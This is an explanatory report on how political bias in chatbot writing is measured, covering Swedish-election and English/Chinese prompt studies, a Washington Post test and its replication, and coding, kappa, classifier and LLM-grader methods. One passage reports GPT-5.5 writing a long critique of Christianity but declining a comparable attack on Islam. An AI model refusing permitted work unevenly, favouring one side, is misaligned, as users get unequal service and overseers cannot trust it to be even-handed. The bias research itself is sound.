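*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared free text with survey answers and found, contrary to its prediction, that politically framed prompts did not generally shift free text more. Free text also varied more between runs. Among the facts a user might disclose, stated ideology had the largest influence, and no other attribute mattered much. Most writing-task studies leave such facts out, but a user who mentions being a socialist may get a different article about a strike than one who does not.

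### Six models before the Swedish election

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted IssueBench to the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy propositions from three Swedish voting advice applications, which match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. The propositions include "Sweden should adopt the euro" and "A wealth tax should be introduced". The researchers translated 77 IssueBench templates that suited political writing, such as policy briefs, speeches and letters to the editor. With three framings, this made

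$$107 \times 77 \times 3 = 24{,}717$$

prompts per model, and 148,302 responses from six models. The team sent each prompt once, between 30 July and 12 August, and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Blank responses, nearly all of them from DeepSeek, reduced the total to 146,350.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into IssueBench's six categories. Bruinsma and colleagues published before they had finished checking Gemini's Swedish labels against human labels. Fewer than 1 percent of the texts were refusals. The table shows the number of propositions on which at least half of a model's texts fell in one category under neutral framing.

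| Model | Only in favour | Mostly in favour | Neutral | Total out of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 5 | 77 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 0 | 43 | 70 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 59 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 0 | 22 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 0 | 31 | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 0 | 11 | 49 |

No model wrote mostly against any proposition. "In favour" means agreeing with the proposition, which could be left-wing or right-wing, so the table does not show political slant. It may not show the models' defaults well either. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and a user who typed that would expect the case for the euro.

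On a scale from −2 (only against) to +2 (only in favour), the five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act. Few Swedes would hold both views, and the most likely explanation is that the models were arguing for whichever proposition the prompt contained.

Comparisons between the models are sounder, because all six received the same prompts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and GPT differed from them mainly by writing more balanced text. Grok differed in content, writing more conservative Swedish text than the others on several subjects. It scored −0.46 on the third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Act, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain its position. It was also more favourable than the others to imprisoning children (+1.40 against +0.63) and to making health and education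 staff report undocumented migrants (+1.22 against −0.03).

Explicit instructions mattered more than any of these differences. Between 97 and 99 percent of each model's texts argued against the proposition when the framing was negative, and between 83 and 93 percent argued in favour when it was positive.

### Which party was nearest

The voting applications record each party's position on a proposition as −2, −1, +1 or +2. If $b_i$ is a model's average score on proposition $i$ and $p_i$ is the party's position, the distance between them is

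$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|.$$

On a third legal gender, for example, Grok scores −0.46, which is 1.54 from the Social Democrats at −2 and 2.46 from the Left Party at +2. These are the average distances for five of the eight parties, from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Centre Party | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
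| DeepSeek | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, though two only by tiny margins. GPT was less than 0.001 closer to them than to the Centre Party, and Grok was about 0.002 closer to them than to the Moderates, the main centre-right party.

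Bruinsma and colleagues then tested whether a model's distances to different parties differed by more than chance. Eight parties make 28 pairs, so each model has 28 tests. A test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no real difference. If the 28 tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{28}$, or 76 percent.

They used Holm's correction, which keeps that overall chance to 5 percent or less. It starts by listing the tests' p-values from smallest to largest. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one.) The smallest must be at or below $0.05/28$, about 0.0018. If it is, the next must be at or below $0.05/27$, the one after that $0.05/26$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and that difference and all the remaining ones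 count as non-significant. If the smallest p-value were 0.004, it would look like strong evidence on its own, but it is above 0.0018, so none of the 28 differences would count as significant.

None of the gaps survived in the Swedish data, not even the largest in the table, between Grok's distances to the Left Party and to the Moderates. This doesn't prove that the models are equally close to every party, because 97 varied propositions may be too few to detect a modest preference. All six models have the same nearest party, but that adds little evidence of a preference because most of them write so similarly.

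Another weakness of the distance formula is that it places a model that scores zero on everything closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. Such a model would be 1 away from every mild party position and 2 away from every strong one, so a party with equal numbers of mild and strong answers would be exactly 1.5 away. The distances to the Social Democrats are all between 1.45 and 1.52, so they may reflect the models' balanced texts as much as any agreement with the party.

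The study does not support calling these models socialist. Every model was closer to the Social Democrats than to the Left Party, the most socialist of the eight parties, though these differences were not significant either.

### English and Chinese prompts

The Swedish study used only one language. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, varied the language and compared models from two countries. They grouped 13,374 news articles by subject and chose 30 issues about the United States from Chinese media and 30 about China from American media. Combining these 60 issues with 100 IssueBench templates, three framings and two languages gave 36,000 prompts per model. The table shows the percentage of texts that were mostly or only against the issue.

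| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 10.5 | 8.1 | 33.4 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 17.8 | 16.3 | 39.7 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 19.2 | 30.2 | 34.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | 19.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 10.8 |

On China issues, every model was less critical in Chinese than in English. On US issues, the two Chinese models were much more critical in Chinese, while the American models hardly changed. In English, DeepSeek was about as critical on China issues as GPT-4o-mini, so an evaluator who tested only in English could have concluded from these averages that DeepSeek's origin made little difference.

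Lim and Röttger separated the effect of language from that of model origin by measuring the divergence between English and Chinese texts from models of the same origin, and between texts from American and Chinese models in the same language. The language effect averaged 0.0663 and the origin effect 0.0559, a small but statistically significant difference. In a simple case with two categories, and on the scale used for IssueBench, these values correspond to swings of about 30 and 28 percentage points. Language had the larger effect on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of Covid-19, while origin had the larger effect on others, including US economic policy and US influence in Latin America.

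The evidence about language is stronger than the evidence about origin, because the researchers changed the language and kept the model the same. Models from different countries also differ in their training data and in other ways, so Lim and Röttger treat the origin result as descriptive, not causal. The grouping of issues is loose too. The "US" list includes reviving a summit between China, Japan and South Korea, and a text opposing the revival is not really a criticism of the United States.

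*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar with nine models and 24 issues. Of the prompting methods tested, changing the language altered a model's stance the most. DeepSeek consistently wrote in support of the Chinese government, while the other models mostly took the opposite side.

### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

A Washington Post test in June 2026 received much wider publicity. In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put 30 political questions to six models. The questions came from an academic survey of how readers perceive slant, and covered subjects such as the electoral college, taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. A system prompt limited responses to 30 words and required a ninth-grade writing level, no first person and no title for "the essay".

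A reporter read each answer and marked whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check consistency, the Post asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, label the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in more than 90 percent. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the other left-only shares: 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40 percent for Grok 4.3. Claude gave both sides in the remaining 57 percent. Grok, which Elon Musk has promoted as "anti-woke", gave more right-leaning answers than any other model,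 but its left-leaning answers still outnumbered them. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

Google and OpenAI told Schaul that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic replied that people don't normally use its products this way and that Claude usually has more room for context. SpaceX (which offers Grok), DeepSeek and Gab did not respond. OpenAI's own earlier evaluation, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, was more favourable. It describes the company's models as near-objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, and estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations are probably not about politics, so the rate among political responses could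 be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 1 percent of the political ones.

### Removing the word limit

Anthropic's objection about length can be tested. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with two of the models. Under the original instructions, the results were close to the Post's, and 38 percent of Claude's answers were left-only. The replication then removed one restriction after another.

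| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| As published by the Post | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit clearly affected both models, though for GPT-5.5, the other instructions mattered even more. The post suggests that the word "essay" may prompt a one-sided argument, but the experiments on single sentences were too small to confirm this.

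The last row also keeps only the questions where at least 30 percent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. Some of the original questions fail that test. One asked whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources, and another apparently treated a ban on labour unions as the right-leaning position, although about half of Republicans approve of unions. A model could therefore be recorded as giving several left-only answers because it rejected ideas that most conservatives also reject.

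Even so, the word limit cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini had the same limit and almost always included both sides. If GPT-5.5 had just run out of room, it should have dropped the left-wing argument about as often as the right-wing one. Instead, it gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, and the choice of questions can only partly explain that imbalance.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also had two newer models score the final set of answers more strictly. Under this scoring, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left-leaning side. The figure for the same GPT-5.5 answers was 15.8 percent when mentioning the other side was enough to count as balance, whereas the stricter scoring also required the text to avoid favouring one side. Most of the lean was mild, and the scorers judged that only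 10.5 percent of the answers took solidly left positions.

### Middle of the road in Sweden, left-leaning in Washington

The Swedish study and the Post test appeared three months apart. Readers could conclude from the Swedish study that chatbots are close to the political centre, and from the Post test that most of them lean clearly left.

| | Swedish study | Washington Post test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write an essay, speech, post or similar text | Answer a question |
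| Length | Up to 1,024 tokens | Up to 30 words |
| Subjects | 107 propositions, mostly from voting guides | 30 US political questions |
| What the judge looked for | Agreement with the proposition | Left-leaning and right-leaning positions |
| Point of comparison | Eight Swedish parties | Whether both US sides appear |

Differences between model versions explain at most some of the contrast. The Swedish team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the Post tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but both studies included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek gave left-only answers to 70 percent of the Post's questions, yet its distances to the Swedish parties did not differ significantly.

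Length and task probably explain more, especially for ChatGPT. The OpenAI model in the Swedish study wrote mainly neutral text on 77 of 107 propositions, while GPT-5.5 argued only one side in five out of six of its answers to the Post. The two may not be the same model, but removing the Post's instructions brought GPT-5.5 much closer to the Swedish result.

What counts as left-wing depends on the country. In the Post's scheme, an answer in favour of tax-funded health care for everyone is left-leaning. In Sweden, where such a system already exists, the same answer would hardly distinguish the large parties, and the voting guides ask instead whether the central government should take health care over from the regions. Bruinsma and colleagues make a similar point about Swedish taxes and welfare when they compare their results with IssueBench's.

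The two studies also combine their results differently. The Post counted each one-sided answer, so a model that leaned left on 15 of 30 questions and gave both sides on the rest had a left-only share of 50 percent. The Swedish distances are averages over taxes, migration, crime and energy, so opposite leanings on different subjects can cancel out. Grok's conservative leaning in texts on migration and gender is obvious when each proposition is examined separately, but it barely shows in the model's party distances.

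### Asking for both sides separately

A newer method does not require defining a balanced answer. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) pair subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. They use identically worded prompts to request praise of both subjects and criticism of both. A judge compares the two texts for differences such as extra caveats, softer verbs or blame that falls on a whole group in one text and only on extremists in the other. In their main example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam", offering a shorter and more qualified criticism instead.

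Scores run from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means the judge found no difference in treatment between any two texts. The scores were 40.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.0 for GPT-5.5, 33.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 25.2 for Grok 4.3. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5, which was large in the Post test, is only 2.5 points here, so a model that presents both sides when asked a question may still argue better for one side when asked to argue.

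These scores do not show which side a model favours. A model that was gentler with socialism than with capitalism would lose as many points as one with the opposite bias. To find out which side a low-scoring model favours, a researcher would have to go back to the pairs and record which side received the better text.

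## How people and programs judge political text

Someone has to decide which way each of a model's texts leans before anyone can count how many lean each way. In the studies of writing tasks, the judge was sometimes a reporter and more often another language model. Researchers also use trained coders, word counts and members of the public. These methods measure different things, so the same article may be rated far left by one and moderate by another.

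### Coders with a codebook

The Manifesto Project has the best-known codebook in political science. Its coders read parties' election programmes and give each statement a numbered category. *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) reports that they have labelled over three million sentences from 5,000 manifestos. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens, 2002) describes how the project hires coders and trains them with a reliability test.

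Most categories include a direction. For example, category 701 is for favourable references to labour groups and 702 is for unfavourable ones. The definitions below summarise the Manifesto Research Group's *Standard Coding Categories Used to Code Party Election Programmes*, except for 415, which the project added later.

| Category | What belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 701 Labour groups: positive | Support for trade unions, the working class or the unemployed; good treatment of employees |
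| 503 Social justice (later "equality") | Fair treatment of all people, fair distribution of resources, an end to discrimination |
| 504 Welfare state expansion | Introducing, keeping or expanding social services or social security |
| 413 Nationalisation | Partial or complete government ownership, including of land |
| 415 Marxist analysis | Positive references to Marxist-Leninist ideology, and use of its terminology |

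The codebook therefore codes support for unions, equality, welfare and public ownership separately from Marxism. Klüver and two co-authors (2023) published a related codebook for coalition agreements that divides category 701 further, with separate entries for work safety, support for unions and higher wages. Under either codebook, a coder has no reason to label an article Marxist just because it backs a strike.

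Category 415 is narrower than Marxism as political philosophers understand it. It suits the language of communist parties, so a coder could easily miss a passage that uses everyday words to trace the owners' income to the packers' working day. The coder would probably put such a passage in 701.

Sentences that reject the market are harder to categorise. Suppose an article says, "Waiting for the market will not cool this building." The codebook has a category for praise of free enterprise (401) but none for criticism of it. The coder might choose market regulation (403), direct government control of the economy (412) or no category at all. A coder looking for the opposite of free enterprise might choose Marxist analysis (415), but this would be a mistake because the sentence makes no claim about class or exploitation. A Catholic, a social democrat or a conservative can also believe that markets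 fail to protect workers from heat.

### A left-right score for six sentences

Researchers often reduce the categories to one number, the right-left index or RILE. It uses 13 categories that the project treats as left-wing and 13 that it treats as right-wing. If $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of statements in each group and $O$ is the number of other statements, then

$$\text{RILE} = 100\times\frac{R-L}{R+L+O}.$$

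The index runs from −100, for a text with only left-wing statements, to +100. The left-wing list of categories in Nikolaev, Ceron and Padó (2023), *Multilingual estimation of political-party positioning*, includes labour groups, welfare expansion, nationalisation and democracy. Social justice and Marxist analysis are on neither the left-wing nor the right-wing list.

Here is an invented text about the warehouse, with a plausible code for each sentence.

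| Sentence | Category | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody should have to pack boxes at 38 degrees. | 701 Labour groups | Left |
| The packers were right to turn to their union. | 701 Labour groups | Left |
| Temporary staff deserve the same respect as everyone else. | 503 Social justice | Neither |
| The town needs a public clinic that can treat heatstroke. | 504 Welfare expansion | Left |
| Packers who fall ill should get sick pay from public insurance. | 504 Welfare expansion | Left |
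| Packers should have a vote on the speed of the line. | 202 Democracy | Left |

Five of the six sentences count as left and none as right, so the score is $100 \times (0-5)/6$, or −83. Nikolaev and colleagues divide the scale into five bands and call everything below −60 "hard left". Yet none of the six sentences mentions profit, ownership or class, and a conservative who believes in private enterprise could agree with all of them. If the coder decided that the sentence about temporary staff was about the good treatment of employees, the score would be −100.

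If the writer replaces that sentence with "The company's profit is the packers' unpaid labour", the text now contains a Marxist claim, but the score stays at −83 because category 415 is on neither list. If the new sentence is instead "The owners are entitled to every dollar of their profit", it belongs in category 401 and the score is −67, still hard left. Six sentences of Marxist analysis would score 0, the centre of the scale.

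The index also counts praise for unions as left-wing but does not count criticism of unions (702) as right-wing. An article with three sentences for the union and three against it therefore scores −50. *The rise of populism and the reconfiguration of the German political space* (2021) uses a separate economic scale that counts 702 as right-wing, so the same article would score 0 on it.

These problems matter less for the texts the index was designed for. A party manifesto covers defence, crime, schools and taxes, so its score reflects which subjects the party emphasises. When a user requests an article about a strike, the user has chosen its only subject, so the score may reflect the request more than the model.

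### How much judges agree

A second coder can check a doubtful code by reading the same text. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit point out in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos* that nearly all of the Manifesto Project's manifestos have had only one coder. When they had several trained coders apply the project's scheme to the same text, reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

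Reliability scores of this kind usually correct for chance, since two judges who label texts at random will sometimes agree. A common measure for two judges is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which they agree. The expected share, $p_e$, is how often they would agree if each judge used every label as often as before but assigned it at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

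The correction matters most for rare labels. "Marxist" is probably one of them, since it is rare even in party manifestos. Benoit and Däubler's *Putting Text in Context* found that Marxist analysis was the least frequent category in a sample of 2,288 manifestos. Suppose two judges read 1,000 articles about the strike, and each labels 20 of them Marxist.

| | Judge B: Marxist | Judge B: not Marxist |
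|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: Marxist** | 2 | 18 |
| **Judge A: not Marxist** | 18 | 962 |

They agree on 964 articles, or 96.4 percent, which looks excellent. But by chance they would agree on $0.02^2 + 0.98^2$, or 96.08 percent, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.964 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.08.$$

Between them, the judges called 38 of the articles Marxist, but they agreed on only 2 of those. A judge who never used the label would agree with Judge A on 98 percent of the articles, more often than Judge B does, but would have a kappa of 0.

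Mistakes also inflate the count of a rare category. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 articles are Marxist, and that a judge correctly classifies 95 percent of the Marxist articles and 95 percent of the others. The judge labels 19 of the 20 as Marxist, but also 49 of the others. The reported total is 68, more than three times the true number, and only 28 percent of those labels are correct. An evaluator can avoid most of this error by having people reread every article that received the label, which is little work when the label is rare.

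The 98 percent match between the Washington Post's reporter and its grading model was also raw agreement. It is good evidence about the common labels but weak evidence about right-only answers, because there were so few of them.

Even a kappa of 1 would not make the labels valid, since two judges can share a mistaken idea of Marxism.

### Counting partisan phrases

Word counts avoid disagreement between coders, because a program always counts the same text in the same way. To build a slant dictionary, researchers compare how often two groups of politicians use each phrase. If Democrats in Congress use phrase $w$ at a rate of $f_D(w)$ and Republicans at a rate of $f_R(w)$, one simple score is

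$$s(w) = \log_2\frac{f_D(w)}{f_R(w)}.$$

A phrase that both parties use equally often scores 0, and each doubling of the ratio of Democratic to Republican use adds 1. A text's slant is the average score of its phrases that appear in the dictionary. Rozado's comparison of chatbot text with remarks in Congress uses a similar word-based measure.

Suppose that Democrats say "unionize" 40 times per million words and Republicans say it 10 times. The word then scores $\log_2 4 = 2$, well on the Democratic side. Three articles about the warehouse might contain these sentences:

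- "The packers should unionize before the summer."
- "The packers would be foolish to unionize."
- "The packers will vote on Friday on whether to unionize."

The word adds the same amount to each article's score, although one supports the union, one opposes it and one takes no side. Democrats may say "unionize" more often because they talk about unions more often. A politician's choice of subject is some evidence about their priorities, but when a model writes about a union at a user's request, the user chose the subject.

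Phrases are better evidence of political leaning when the parties have different names for the same thing. American Republicans often call the tax on inherited wealth the "death tax", while Democrats call it the "estate tax". The topic can't explain which name a model uses, although the model may be quoting someone.

A dictionary built from the language of two American parties is particularly bad at finding Marxism. Neither party uses "surplus value" often enough to give it a reliable score, and ordinary words such as "workers" would dominate the average. Benoit and colleagues illustrate the wider problem with two sentences that both favour workers. One is from *Das Kapital*, where Marx compares capital to a vampire that "lives only by sucking living labour". The other is from the 2019 manifesto of Britain's Liberal Democrats, who promise an independent review of how to set a living wage.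 A human reader immediately sees that Marx's position is far more radical, but word-counting methods struggle to detect the difference.

### Classifiers trained on manifestos

A trained classifier can use more of the sentence than a phrase list does. It learns from many sentences labelled by human coders to predict the labels of new ones. Nikolaev and colleagues did this with 1,314 manifestos from 41 countries, in 27 languages. They trained the classifier on older manifestos and tested it on recent ones, then tested it on manifestos from countries left out of the training data. These are the results for the same base model, the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa.

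| Test | Correct among 143 categories | Correct among left, right and other | Rank correlation with human-coded RILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos from 2019–2021 | 51% | 76% | 0.88 |
| Manifestos from an unfamiliar country | 46% | 70% | 0.72 |

The middle column makes the results look better than they are, because a program that always answered "other" would correctly label about 63 percent of the recent sentences and 59 percent of those in the second test.

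Scores for whole manifestos are more accurate than labels for single sentences because many of the errors cancel out. If the classifier labels about as many left-wing sentences as right-wing as it does the reverse, the total hardly changes. The manifestos in this study had about 930 statements each. A chatbot's article might have only 12, and if the errors are independent, the random error in its score would be about nine times as large as in a manifesto's. Errors about a rare category do not cancel, because there are few true cases to miss and many other sentences to mislabel.

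Scores can also correlate well with the correct ones and still be seriously wrong. Nikolaev and colleagues tried BigBird, a program that predicts a score directly from long stretches of text. Its scores for recent manifestos had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the correct ones, so it put the parties in roughly the right order. But the scores were all very close to zero, which placed nearly all the parties in the centre.

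Chatbot text probably differs from a manifesto classifier's training data more than a foreign manifesto does. Parties write manifestos to state their own positions, so a classifier can learn to treat "the packers deserve better pay" as support for the packers. In a chatbot's article, the same words may be attributed to union leaders and followed by the company's reply. Before using a manifesto classifier on model outputs, an evaluator should have people label a few hundred of the outputs and check the classifier against those labels.

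### Language models as graders

Language models can take account of who is speaking, and researchers can instruct them in ordinary language. They have become the usual graders in studies of chatbots. Benoit and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of the models' accuracy, using 235 manifestos in 21 languages.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a short English summary of every manifesto's content on each of six issues, such as immigration and economic policy. Each model then rated all three summaries on a seven-point scale, or answered "not applicable" if a summary contained no position. The researchers ran the rating step once with sample ratings in the prompt and once without, then averaged the resulting ratings (up to 18 per party and issue).

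Benoit and colleagues compared these averages with surveys in which political scientists had rated the same parties. For most issues the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92. To estimate how high it could reasonably be, they split the experts from one survey into two random groups 1,000 times and compared the groups' averages. These usually correlated at about 0.90, so the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. When they repeated the work three months later, the new results correlated with the old ones at above 0.95.

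The experts' and models' ratings differed most on decentralisation, and to a lesser extent on the environment. Experts thought parties' views on moving power to the regions varied widely, but almost every manifesto favoured it. The Manifesto Project's human coders had also found hardly any statements against it. The experts apparently knew about positions that parties preferred not to publish, while the models rated the published text. The models' ratings are therefore more useful here for describing a text.

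When a manifesto did not mention an issue, Claude and Gemini tended to write only that it was missing, while GPT-4o was more likely to add that the party's general ideology suggested a certain position. Benoit and colleagues leave it to researchers to decide whether they want such inferences. In a study of Marxism, these inferences would be harmful, because a grader that makes them could read an article in favour of the strike and attribute to it a view on who should own the warehouse. This error would be easier to catch if the grader had a separate "not stated" answer for each claim and had to support every positive answer with a quotation.

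Success with party manifestos may not carry over to chatbots, whose outputs often differ much less from one another. Suppose that a grader's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. If the true positions of the texts have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors are unrelated to them, the correlation between ratings and true positions is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.6^2}}.$$

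For parties that range from communists to nationalists, $\sigma$ might be 1.5, and the correlation is 0.93. For several chatbots that write cautious, balanced articles, $\sigma$ might be 0.3, and the correlation falls to 0.45. The grader is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second it can't reliably tell which texts are further left.

A grader may also ignore the codebook. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest", which one research project defines to include rallies in support of a politician and another defines to exclude them. A language model may apply the general idea of a protest it learned from its training data, whichever definition the researcher supplies. Halterman and Keith tested four small open models on three political codebooks, including the Manifesto Project's, and found that the models had trouble following the definitions. Further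 training on human-coded examples improved performance by up to 55 percent.

Today's graders are much larger than the models in that study and probably follow instructions better. But "Marxist" has unusually many loose uses, so the risk is still worth checking. An evaluator can have the model grade the same articles twice with the same definition, calling the category "Marxist" the first time and "category 7" the second. If the number of positive labels falls sharply the second time, the grader was relying on the word.

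People also worry that a left-leaning grader will mistake left-wing text for neutral text. The evidence for this is limited. In Benoit and colleagues' study, the models spread the parties across the scale much as the experts did on economic policy, social policy, immigration and the European Union, so a large shift relative to the experts is unlikely. However, the experts could share the same lean. Sakhawat and colleagues tested whether models' questionnaire scores predict their errors in rating news articles, but the test was too small to settle the question.

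Evaluators can test a grader more directly with mirrored texts. They could write one article defending the packers and another defending the company, with the same number of arguments, the same caveats and equally strong language. An even-handed grader should place both equally far from the centre. If the grader rates the defence of the company as strongly right-wing and the defence of the packers as mildly left-wing, the evaluator has measured its bias and can correct for it.

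### Ordinary readers

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked Americans to judge pairs of answers without being told which models wrote them. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people. If spread evenly, that would be about 250 evaluations for each model on each question.

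*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The models of Elon Musk's company xAI had the second strongest, although xAI advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Readers' average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models did not differ significantly from neutral.

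The most convincing part of the result is that both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant. If only Republicans had seen one, the simplest explanation would have been that the answers were to the left of their own views. That explanation fits the Democrats' ratings less well, because many Democrats should find a mildly left-leaning answer close to their own views.

Perceived slant is a good measure of how answers strike American readers, which matters to a company that wants both parties to trust its product. It does not measure accuracy, and Hall acknowledges that people may see a correct statement as biased and an incorrect one as neutral. This is less of a problem for most of the questions, which concerned conflicts of values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. One model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because everyone deserves a second chance, without mentioning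 victims' families or deterrence. Readers saw this answer as left-leaning, a judgement that doesn't depend on any disputed fact.

These ratings also cannot show that a model is socialist or Marxist. The participants judged whether answers favoured one American party's side, and an answer can strongly favour a side without containing any political theory. Asking participants whether an answer was socialist would not help much, because Americans use the word to mean such different things.

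Perceptions can also depend on style. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant and rated the answers as better, and Republicans' perceptions changed the most. These answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". Some were also more balanced, such as a Google model's answer on the death penalty, which gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided. But a model could add the same words to a one-sided argument, and researchers could not tell from the ratings alone whether readers were responding to the arguments or to the tone. They could test this by adding a sentence about the complexity of the issue to half the copies of an otherwise identical article. If readers rated those copies as more neutral, the difference would be due to tone.

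## What political slant is measured against

A judge who marks an article as left-leaning is comparing it with something, even if the codebook never names it. If $x$ is the position of a text on a left-right scale and $b$ is the position that the judge treats as neutral, the slant is

$$s = x - b.$$

Reading the article more carefully gives a better estimate of $x$ but no information about the baseline $b$, so evaluators have to get $b$ from somewhere else. They have used political parties, opinion polls, how a model treats the opposite request, and government rules. On the Political Compass, the baseline is the zero point the site's makers chose.

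### One answer in two countries

Suppose a user asks whether a pay deal for warehouse packers should apply to other warehouses, and the model writes: "When a union and most employers in an industry agree on pay, the law should extend the agreement to the remaining employers." In the United States, unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time, and proposals to bind companies to agreements they never signed come mainly from the left. But in the Netherlands, the labour minister has since 1937 had the power to extend industry agreements, and centre-right governments have kept it.

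The sentence might score 4 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). If the two main American parties were at 3 and 8 on this question, their midpoint would be 5.5, and the sentence would be 1.5 points left of it. If the main Dutch parties were at 3 and 5, their midpoint would be 4, and the sentence would have no slant. These numbers are invented, but the same sentence would also have a different slant with real numbers wherever the parties' midpoint differed.

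Using the midpoint between the parties as the centre is a choice, and an average weighted by votes could give a different result. If the American party at 8 had won 60 percent of the vote, the weighted average would be $0.4\times 3 + 0.6\times 8 = 6$, and the sentence would be 2 points left of centre instead of 1.5.

### Political parties as the baseline

Parties are a convenient baseline because they vote on thousands of specific proposals and leave a public record. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on the same motions as three parliaments. The researchers collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. They kept only the part of each motion that proposes an action, because the preamble often argues for that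 action. They instructed the models to answer only with a vote for or against the motion. For Spain, where members of parliament can abstain, the models could too.

To place the models on a map, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate European parties. One scale covers economics, from left to right. The other covers social and cultural questions, from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. A statistical method called partial least squares then finds the motions on which votes best track the experts' ratings. In its simplest form, it gives each motion $m$ a weight $w_m$ and predicts a party's rating from the weighted sum of its votes $v_m$, where $+1$ is for and $-1$ is against:

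$$t = \sum_m w_m v_m, \qquad \hat{y} = a + b\,t.$$

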